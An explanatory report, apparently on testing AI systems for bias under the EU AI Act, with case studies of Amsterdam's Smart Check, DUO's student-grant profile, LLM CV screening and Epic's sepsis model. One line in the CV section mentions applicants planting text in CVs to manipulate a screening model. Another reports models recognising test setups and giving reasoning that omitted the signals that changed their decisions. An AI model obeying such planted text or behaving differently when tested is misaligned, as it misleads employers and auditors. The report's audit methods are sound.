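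Outsiders could check Smart Check because the city was unusually cooperative. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to city staff, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. An auditor could do the same, but would need some trust that the totals are genuine.

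The city's records were also too incomplete for its staff to recreate the original split of the files into training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions still held, but a provider should store the exact split, weights, threshold and model version with each test result.

Records also go out of date. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman ended the pilot. It lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

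Such documents can be slow to obtain. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, asked the country's ten largest municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, and all but two missed the legal deadline for a decision. The AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include its test reports. The provider must be able to show this documentation to the authorities, but the Act gives the public no general right to see it.

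## Dutch student grant checks: testing for bias without records of ethnic origin

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had no data on its students' migration background, whereas Amsterdam could test Smart Check for bias using applicants' nationality, which it had on file. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple risk profile to choose which students to check for misuse of the grant for living away from home. That grant was worth about €200 a month more than the grant for students living with their parents, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

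Journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency raised the alarm in 2023, after lawyers told them that 367 of their 376 student clients in these cases had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the profile and allowed only random checks, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. In March 2024 he and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. The profile had scored more than 350,000 students, and the government announced €61 million in compensation, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

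### How DUO chose whom to visit

DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to examine the checks. Its first report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing prejudice"), gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 came from a table based on the student's age and the distance to their parents' address, with more points for students who were younger or lived closer. R3 was a correction based on the student's age and how long they had lived away from home.

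Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Suppose two students are the same age and live equally far from their parents, and R2 and R3 add up to 70 for each. If one is at the lowest vocational levels and the other at university, the first would score 84 and the second 56, so DUO would treat only the first as high risk.

DUO staff then worked through a list for each region, roughly from the highest score down, and picked students for a home visit. They had instructions to skip student houses and look for students registered close to their parents. They could also see each student's name. An outside firm made the visits. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the address, it could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

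### How Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data

DUO knew whom it had checked, and Statistics Netherlands (CBS) knew where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes how they combined the two:

1. DUO sent CBS a file on its grant recipients, with the three criteria, the risk category, whether staff had selected the student and what the visit found.
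2. CBS added each student's origin from its own records, based on the countries where the student and the parents were born.
3. CBS counted the students of each origin in every category and combination that the auditor had requested. There were 1,401 such groups across all the years studied.
4. CBS rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.
5. DUO and Algorithm Audit received only the finished tables.

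The auditor could then compare rates without learning any student's origin. With invented counts, the calculation looks like this:

| | Dutch origin | Non-European background | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| High risk | 800 (10%) | 400 (20%) | 2.0 |
| Visited | 40 (0.5%) | 60 (3%) | 6.0 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 30 (0.4%) | 30 (1.5%) | 4.0 |

Rounding hardly affects the first two rows but matters in the others. A count shown as 40 could be anything from 35 to 44, and one shown as 60 anything from 55 to 64, so the true ratio for visits could be anywhere from 5.0 to 7.3.

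With this method, the auditor also has to request the right breakdowns in advance and cannot go back to individual cases. Country of birth is only a stand-in for ethnic origin, so a student whose grandparents immigrated counts as Dutch.

Errors in the agency's own file produce errors in the totals. DUO's data team gave Algorithm Audit an extract for the first report that included records from the wrong years. The mistake was discovered in February 2024, and the auditor had to correct its analysis.

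CBS published its tables and Algorithm Audit published its code, so anyone can check the calculations, but outsiders cannot check how the tables were derived from DUO's database. The addendum gives a total of 2,810 students selected in 2014, but its breakdown by risk category adds up to 3,180. The difference may be due to visits that never took place, and it barely changes the ratios, but a provider should explain such gaps in its test report.

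### What the totals showed

The results for 2014, the last year in which students at all levels could receive the grant, were:

| | Students | Share with non-European background | Chance relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
| High risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
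| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | not given |

The profile doubled the chance of a high-risk score for students with a non-European background, and the staff's selection then made the disparity much larger. Even among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate the cause of the disparity, so this is only weak evidence that they were not. The instructions alone could have produced much of the effect, for example by exempting student houses.

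The last row is harder to interpret. Algorithm Audit attributes the large share of misuse cases mainly to a "magnifying glass effect", meaning that DUO looked harder at one group and so found more misuse there. That explains the number of cases but not the share of visits that found misuse. The published totals imply that this share was about 60% for students with a non-European background and about one in six for everyone else. The totals don't show whether misuse was more common among the selected students with a non-European background, or whether DUO selected the others less well or judged the evidence from visits differently.

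A random sample could, if it were large enough. DUO had drawn one of 387 students in 2014, and about 14 of them (3.6%) had misused the grant. If 22% of the sample had a non-European background, one would expect only about three cases of misuse among them.

In 2019 the ratio for high-risk scores was 0.9, close to parity, yet staff were 3.6 times as likely to select a student with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. DUO gave no usable score to students whose distance from their parents was unknown, a group that included many migrants from outside Europe. Among students with a usable score, 48% of those with a non-European background were in the high-risk group, compared with 34% of everyone else, according to the published totals. A bias test should therefore report missing scores as a separate outcome for each group.

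### How a neutral criterion becomes a proxy

The profile treated all students with the same characteristics alike. If each combination of characteristics is a cell, a group's high-risk rate is:

high-risk rate = sum over all cells of (share of the group in the cell × share of the cell scored high risk)

The second factor is the same for every group, so groups can differ only because their members are spread differently across the cells. A criterion works as a proxy when a group is concentrated at some of the criterion's values and the rule gives those values more points.

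Education and distance from parents each met both conditions. In 2014, 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was 42.1% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away.

Age was also linked to origin, since 43.2% of recipients aged 25 or over had a non-European background. But the profile gave more points to younger students, so this criterion reduced the disparity. A correlation with origin is therefore not enough to show that a criterion does harm, and the auditor also has to check which group the criterion gives more points to.

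To measure how much each criterion contributes, the auditor can remove one at a time and recalculate. Suppose the invented profile above marks students as high risk if they are in vocational education and live near their parents:

| Rule | Dutch origin | Non-European background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational and near | 800 of 8,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Near only (education removed) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 1.4 |
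| Vocational only (distance removed) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 900 of 2,000 | 1.8 |

Removing education reduces the disparity more, so education contributes more to it. Group totals are enough for this test if they cover every combination of education, age and distance. CBS supplied totals for all 180 combinations, so an auditor could test almost any alternative profile, apart from the R3 correction.

### Whether the criteria were justified

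A proxy can be lawful, because under EU law indirect discrimination can be justified if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A criterion that does not predict misuse can hardly be appropriate, so the auditor should test whether each criterion predicts it. This test requires a random sample, because the students whom DUO selected for checks were not representative.

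Algorithm Audit compared misuse rates between the categories of each criterion in the random samples of 2014 and 2017. It found no adequate support for using age. Misuse rates differed significantly between education categories in 2014 but not in 2017, which the auditor considered too inconsistent to base a profile on. Some distance categories predicted misuse, including living within a kilometre of one's parents. Education was the hardest criterion to defend because it was a strong proxy for ethnic origin and there was only weak evidence that it predicted misuse.

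These tests were limited. The 2017 sample had only 293 students and about 11 cases of misuse. Comparing nine distance categories in pairs takes 36 tests, so one or two could appear significant by chance.

The points also have to be proportionate to the risk. Students registered in the same postcode area as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to receive a visit. Algorithm Audit said this was probably because DUO counted distance twice, once in the score and again in the instructions to staff, and recommended using each criterion in only one step.

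DUO could not show where the profile's weights came from. It had derived them in 2010 from data on 934 students, but nobody had recorded how it chose those students, and the surviving spreadsheet no longer contained the formulas. If officials picked the students by hand, the profile may reflect their suspicions. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO reviewed the profile for direct discrimination and found none, but it does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination.

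The strongest point in DUO's favour is that in 2014 its process found misuse in 38.9% of the cases selected, more than ten times the rate in the random sample. Algorithm Audit did not rule out a better-founded profile based on a larger random sample. In June 2026, however, a Dutch state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). It argued that filtering people by education or postcode too easily introduces a prohibited distinction. The DUO case supports this concern but does not show that a properly tested profile would fail in the same way.

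### Other ways to find the groups

Few companies can get a national statistics office to do this work. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) lists asking people directly, data donation campaigns and inference from other data as possible substitutes. Each adds its own error, which can be illustrated with the invented population above, where the true high-risk rates are 10% for students of Dutch origin and 20% for those with a non-European background.

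*Asking volunteers* gives the most direct information about origin, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of students respond, except that only 20% of high-risk students with a non-European background do, because they distrust the agency. The survey then reaches 80 high-risk students in that group and 640 others, an apparent rate of 11%. The disparity has almost vanished. Selection can also exaggerate: the lawyers' clients were 97.6% students with a migration background, while 79–85% of all students who filed objections had a non-European one. (The definitions differ slightly.)

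*Inferring origin from names* puts some students in the wrong group. Suppose a name classifier recognises 80% of students with a non-European background and wrongly assigns 5% of Dutch-origin students to that group. The measured rates become 18% and 10.5%, and their ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7. This assumes the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the risk score. If they are related, the measured ratio could be too high or too low.

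Postcode statistics are cruder still, because they describe all of an area's residents rather than just its students. Algorithm Audit rejected them for this reason, although the consultancy PwC used them in a parallel investigation. Before the CBS data arrived, the evidence came from surnames and estimates. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that the official figures showed a larger difference. Errors in the earlier evidence may have made the difference look smaller, but there may be other reasons.

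*Clustering* needs no data on origin. Holstege and colleagues used an algorithm that starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most. They set aside 20% of the data to test whether the differences between clusters were real. The method produced three clusters, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students were labelled high risk. Using the CBS totals, the researchers estimated that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

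This is encouraging, but the algorithm grouped students by the same three criteria that the profile used to score them, so it was bound to find that students with high-scoring characteristics had high scores. Without the CBS totals, nobody could have told which clusters contained a protected group. The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run, the worst cluster contained only students at the higher vocational levels, although the share with a non-European background was largest at the lowest levels. Clustering is useful for deciding where to look for bias, but it cannot show that a system is unbiased.

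*Synthetic data* are artificial records that imitate real ones. They can show how a rule responds to different kinds of students, but they reproduce the link between origin and, say, distance only if the software that generates them has learned it from real data on origin. Otherwise the developer has to assume the link that the test is supposed to measure.

### Article 4a

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. People can consent to this processing, but van Bekkum notes that valid consent is often impossible to obtain. Age and sex are not special categories, so this prohibition doesn't prevent a provider from using them to test for bias.

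The original AI Act made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and kept the same safeguards. A provider may process special categories only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
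- technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, including by pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives or gains access to the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner;
- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

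Under the first condition, a provider will struggle to justify collecting each person's origin if it could get anonymous group totals, as in the CBS method, and those totals would answer the question. The fourth condition makes it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor, who may instead have to send code to the provider and receive totals back, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

The amendment also extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Under the same six conditions, they may use it to look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Testing under the extension is optional. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission to prepare for their duty under Article 10.

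The EU's data protection authorities had reservations about the extension and, in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). The final text includes the strict test and the full set of safeguards. It meets the request on scope only in part, because it limits the kinds of bias that justify the processing but covers any AI system, however minor.

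### Whether the profile would be high-risk

The AI Act probably doesn't cover DUO's profile, because the profile may not be an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. Some systems without training do qualify, such as expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but DUO's profile only looked up points in a table and multiplied them. Algorithm Audit states that the profile involved no AI, while van Bekkum calls it an AI system. The best argument for his view is that DUO derived the weights from data.

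A trained model that used the same three criteria would be much more likely to fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Annex III entry on public benefits, which would probably have covered Smart Check, also covers decisions to reclaim benefits, and a student grant plausibly counts as a benefit. The exemption in Article 6(3) would not apply, because the model would profile students.

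Other laws apply to the simple version. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory check was invalid, according to *DUO CUB*, a project page on the audit. The next month, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. But if the profile is not an AI system, Article 4a does not apply to it, so an agency that wanted to test it for ethnic bias would need another legal basis for using data on ethnic origin, or would have to ask the statistics office for totals.

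## Screening CVs with a language model: testing a system built on someone else's model

DUO had no data on its students' origins, but it did have its own formula. Many providers of CV screening tools have neither data on applicants' origins nor a model of their own. They rent a general-purpose language model from a supplier such as OpenAI or Google, write a prompt with instructions for judging applicants, and sell the result to employers. They must show that their tool meets Articles 10, 14 and 15, even though they cannot inspect the supplier's training data.

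In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for this situation, with 94 items and 488 questions. They wrote it with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The system they consider extracts the text of CVs and job descriptions, scores each match and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision but may follow biased advice.

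### Article 10 without the training data

Article 10(6) limits the data requirements to testing data when no model is trained. Whether it covers a firm that only writes prompts is debatable, because the firm trained nothing but its product depends on a trained model. Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10 to the testing data. This reading is more workable, because the firm cannot examine training data it cannot obtain. But it leaves a gap, since the model's supplier has no duty to examine that data with recruitment in mind. The Commission's future guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 could settle the question.

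If the firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on an employer's past hiring decisions, Article 10 applies in full to those records.

Even on the narrower reading, the provider has to justify its choice of test CVs. The checklist covers which formats and languages the system accepts, how the provider checked any translation, who labelled the CVs and whether the CVs represent the real context of use. A firm that tests its tool on the CVs of American software engineers and sells it to Finnish hospitals would have trouble answering these questions.

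### What to ask the supplier

The Act entitles the provider of the screening system to the documentation in Annex XII, which describes the model, its development and the origin of its data in general terms. The fuller documentation in Annex XI goes only to the authorities. A voluntary EU code of practice adds a standard form on intended uses, known limitations and integration. Punzi and colleagues conclude that it still leaves significant gaps for firms that build on someone else's model.

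Article 25(4) is potentially more useful. It requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, is supposed to recommend voluntary model terms but has not yet published any. A sensible provider would ask for:

- a statement of whether the model is suitable for recruitment, and under what conditions;
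- the results of the supplier's own bias tests, including the languages and groups tested;
- a fixed version of the model and a date until which it will stay available;
- advance notice of changes, including changes to default settings;
- enough access to run thousands of test CVs.

A small software firm may not get much of this from a supplier with far more bargaining power, so its case will depend heavily on testing outputs. Output tests can show whether the finished tool treats equally qualified applicants differently, and they cover the prompt and the text extraction as well as the model. They cannot show whether the training data were representative, and they provide little evidence about jobs or groups that the provider did not test.

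Old test CVs may also have been in the model's training data, which would make the results unreliable. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new CVs from current job advertisements.

### The paired test

Economists developed the paired test to study human recruiters. They sent employers applications that were identical except for names that suggested different groups, then compared the replies. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

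A provider can do the same with a language model. The provider invents the applicants and assigns their groups itself, so it needs no sensitive data about real people and no permission under Article 4a.

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 pairs through its tool. The CVs in each pair are the same, but version A has a name common in one group and version B a name common in another. The results are invented:

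| | B shortlisted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 340 | 60 |
| A rejected | 30 | 570 |

The tool treated both versions alike in 910 pairs, which therefore reveal nothing about which name did better. If the name made no difference, the other 90 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

McNemar's statistic = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

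Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only 5% of tests, and a value of 10 or more in about one test in 600. This is strong evidence that the name mattered. (Some versions of the formula subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 here.)

The tool shortlisted 40% of the A versions and 37% of the B versions, a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. If the provider had treated the versions as two unrelated groups, as the formula from the Amsterdam case does, the margin would have been 4.3 points and it could have dismissed the gap as chance. The tool would also easily pass the American four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.93, but that offers little reassurance because the name is the only difference between the applicants.

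The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap the provider wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true gap g, when a share d of pairs have different outcomes, the provider needs approximately:

number of pairs = 7.84 × d / g²

With d at 9%, as in the example, finding a gap of 3 points takes about 800 pairs, and a gap of 1 point takes about 7,000. Both numbers rise if many pairs reuse the same CV or job advertisement, because the results of those pairs are not independent.

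McNemar's test can also miss a problem. If the outcome had changed with the name for 120 applicants in 1,000 instead of 90, with 60 changes in each direction, the statistic would be zero. Some of these changes may be random, so the provider should also run version A twice and count how often the outcome changes.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in nearly one million CV summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the candidate's name, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions, an effect that an ordinary fairness test might not detect.

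### What the experiments found

Early tests pointed to familiar forms of discrimination. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match CVs to jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured female-associated names in 11.1% of cases. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also preferred profiles associated with White people to those associated with Black people.

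Later models often show the opposite bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs per model. The 2023 model, GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao, Jiang and Yan call this a reversal between generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so there is little evidence about the older generation.

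Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that bias can depend heavily on the prompt. They gave models CVs from the IT sector and instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page and the models answered only "yes" or "no", GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points.

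Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A provider therefore cannot replace paired tests with a review of the model's explanations.

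Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by adjusting the models' internal calculations. A firm renting a closed model cannot do this because it has no access to those calculations. This is a reasonable argument for using models with downloadable weights in recruitment.

The results for newer models are more encouraging. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points. The 95% interval ran from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 points in the other.

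This is good evidence that names have little effect on these models in simple tests, but much weaker evidence about a deployed tool, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only 12 basic CVs for hiring. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added realistic details.

When the models in the experiment ranked four identical CVs with different names, they always returned a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias, but they did so only 2% of the time when the CVs also differed in quality. A provider whose system ranks applicants side by side should therefore test it with names mixed among CVs of varying quality, and balance the names across many rounds.

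Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size in the triage results to see whether their method could find them. The method estimated a planted difference of 0.50 positions at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A provider that reports no bias should include this kind of check.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what the model has to produce. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and gave them to five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Every model gave the male version a higher average salary estimate, by 1% to 2.8%, but the lists of recommended jobs differed only slightly in how managerial they were. A tool that recommends both interviews and salaries needs a separate test for each.

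*The signal of group membership* also affects the result. Besides varying the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". A smaller test separated the two signals. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

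Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals of a user's race in requests for health, salary and legal advice. The choice of signal affected the models' answers more than whether it indicated a Black or a White user, and sometimes reversed the direction of the measured bias. This is a good reason to test CV screening with more than one signal, although the study did not cover hiring decisions.

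Removing names does not solve the problem. In a Singapore setting, Tan and colleagues gave 18 models CVs without names that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, and they favoured signals associated with Chinese and White men, nearly the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found. Asking the models for reasons sometimes widened the gaps.

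Applicants who use a chatbot to write their CVs may add such signals. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German CVs from the same profiles under different names. After the researchers removed the names and gendered word forms, a simple classifier could still reliably tell which CVs had been written for men and which for women. Signals of Turkish or German origin were much weaker. The study did not test whether the remaining signals affect hiring.

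*The job* can also change the result. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, some favoured women and Black applicants for software engineering. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

Most of these experiments used American names and categories. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used a Japanese setting and found that four of five models gave significantly higher scores to CVs with female names. But a provider can't learn from American or Japanese results how its tool treats a Turkish name in Germany or a Roma name in Romania. The provider needs to test several local names for each group, because *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names also suggest social class and vary in how strongly they signal race.

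### Stability and choosing the better candidate

A tool that shortlisted people at random would pass a paired test, given enough pairs. So the provider also has to show that the tool can identify the better candidate, which is part of accuracy under Article 15.

Castleman and colleagues tested whether language models choose the better-qualified CV. They removed one to three required qualifications from a CV, or added one to three preferred ones, so that they knew which version was better. When the two versions differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% to 50%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose. A refusal is less harmful than a wrong choice if a recruiter then reads both CVs, so a provider should consider letting its tool decline to choose.

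The tool should also give the same answer when only the presentation changes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates in four ways: making them wordier, turning bullet points into paragraphs, polishing the prose as a chatbot would, and imitating the errors that occur when software extracts text from a document. They scored each CV separately and checked whether the rewriting changed how two candidates compared.

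Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons changed. These figures overstate the number of reversals, because they also count ties that became preferences. The models were also small and fairly old, so stronger ones may do better. For the one model with a published breakdown, extraction errors changed the most comparisons (47%), so an applicant could lose a place on the shortlist because the system misread a two-column layout.

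Providers should test several other changes:

- *Repeating the request.* *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had AI models rate the same CVs in three separate runs. Agreement was good or excellent for most models but poor for two.
- *Reordering the applicants.* Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect about as large as any demographic difference they measured in the rankings. In tests unrelated to hiring, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models chose earlier options more often as the list grew. Scoring applicants separately avoids the problem, and shuffling the list several times reduces it.
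- *Translating the CV.* This matters in the EU, where one employer may receive applications in several languages. The provider can have professionals translate the same CVs into each supported language and compare the differences in score with those between repeated runs. Consistently lower scores for Polish CVs, for example, could lead to indirect discrimination.
- *Changing who wrote the text.* A model may prefer its own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a test in which a model chooses between its own summary of a candidate and one by a person or another model, with the order balanced.

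Some applicants also write text meant to manipulate the model, which is similar to the adversarial examples that Article 15(5) covers. The provider should check that the tool treats everything in a CV as information about the applicant and never as an instruction.

### Records and retesting

An auditor should be able to repeat the test, or at least see exactly what the provider did. The provider should keep:

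- the supplier, the exact model version and the date of each test;
- the full prompt, including any text from the employer;
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model may use and whether it reasons before answering;
- the version of the software that extracts text from CVs;
- the test CVs, the lists of names and the reasons for choosing them;
- the order in which the tool presented applicants to the model;
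- every raw answer, including refusals and errors;
- the four counts from each paired test and the results of repeated runs;
- the thresholds for passing, and when the provider set them.

The model version is essential because results from one version may not apply to the next. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Individual decisions can change even more. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) had three models judge the same CVs, and the models' final judgements differed for 39% of the CVs.

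The provider should therefore do a full retest before releasing the tool with any new model version, even if the supplier describes the update as minor. It should do the same when it changes the prompt, the reasoning setting, the text extraction or the shortlisting threshold, or extends the tool to a new language, country or type of job. The findings of Karvonen and Marks suggest that an employer may also introduce a bias the provider never tested for by pasting its own company description into the prompt. The provider should either test a range of such descriptions or stop employers from adding them.

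Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. Punzi and colleagues suggest version control, monitoring for unusual outputs and a fallback for when the supplier's service fails. It would also cost little to run the same few hundred pairs every week. If more outcomes change than in repeated runs of an unchanged model, the provider should investigate and, if the model has changed, run the full test on new CVs.

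An update that counts as a substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider that specifies from the start which tests a new model version must pass has a good argument that a routine update does not qualify. That argument would be much harder to make if the provider replaced the model with a competitor's without such a plan.

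## A hospital's sepsis warning: testing whether declared accuracy holds in use

Unlike a CV screener, which a provider can test on invented applicants, a system that predicts illness has to be tested on real patients, and patients at another hospital may be different. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented case in which a developer's stated accuracy did not hold up elsewhere.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment improves survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise at first. More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the EU, such software would very probably be high-risk as a medical device under Annex I, so Article 15 would apply from August 2028.

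### The declared accuracy and the Michigan test

The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from a patient's record. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold set by the hospital. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

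Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had supplied no data for its development. This is called external validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, their counts give this confusion matrix:

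| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the flagged stays, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. If staff had re-examined patients each time the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

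### Choosing a measure of accuracy

*The AUC* measures how well a model ranks patients. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 2, and four without it score 7, 3, 1 and 1. These patients form 12 pairs of one with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in nine of them, so the AUC is 9/12 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing models because it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, but for the same reason a hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts to expect.

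*Sensitivity* is the medical name for the true positive rate, the share of actual cases that the model flags. In Michigan it was 843 / 2,552 = 33%. Sensitivity matters most when the main danger is missing a case, but it has to be read with a second measure, because a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%.

*Precision* matters most for an alarm that interrupts people, because staff who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

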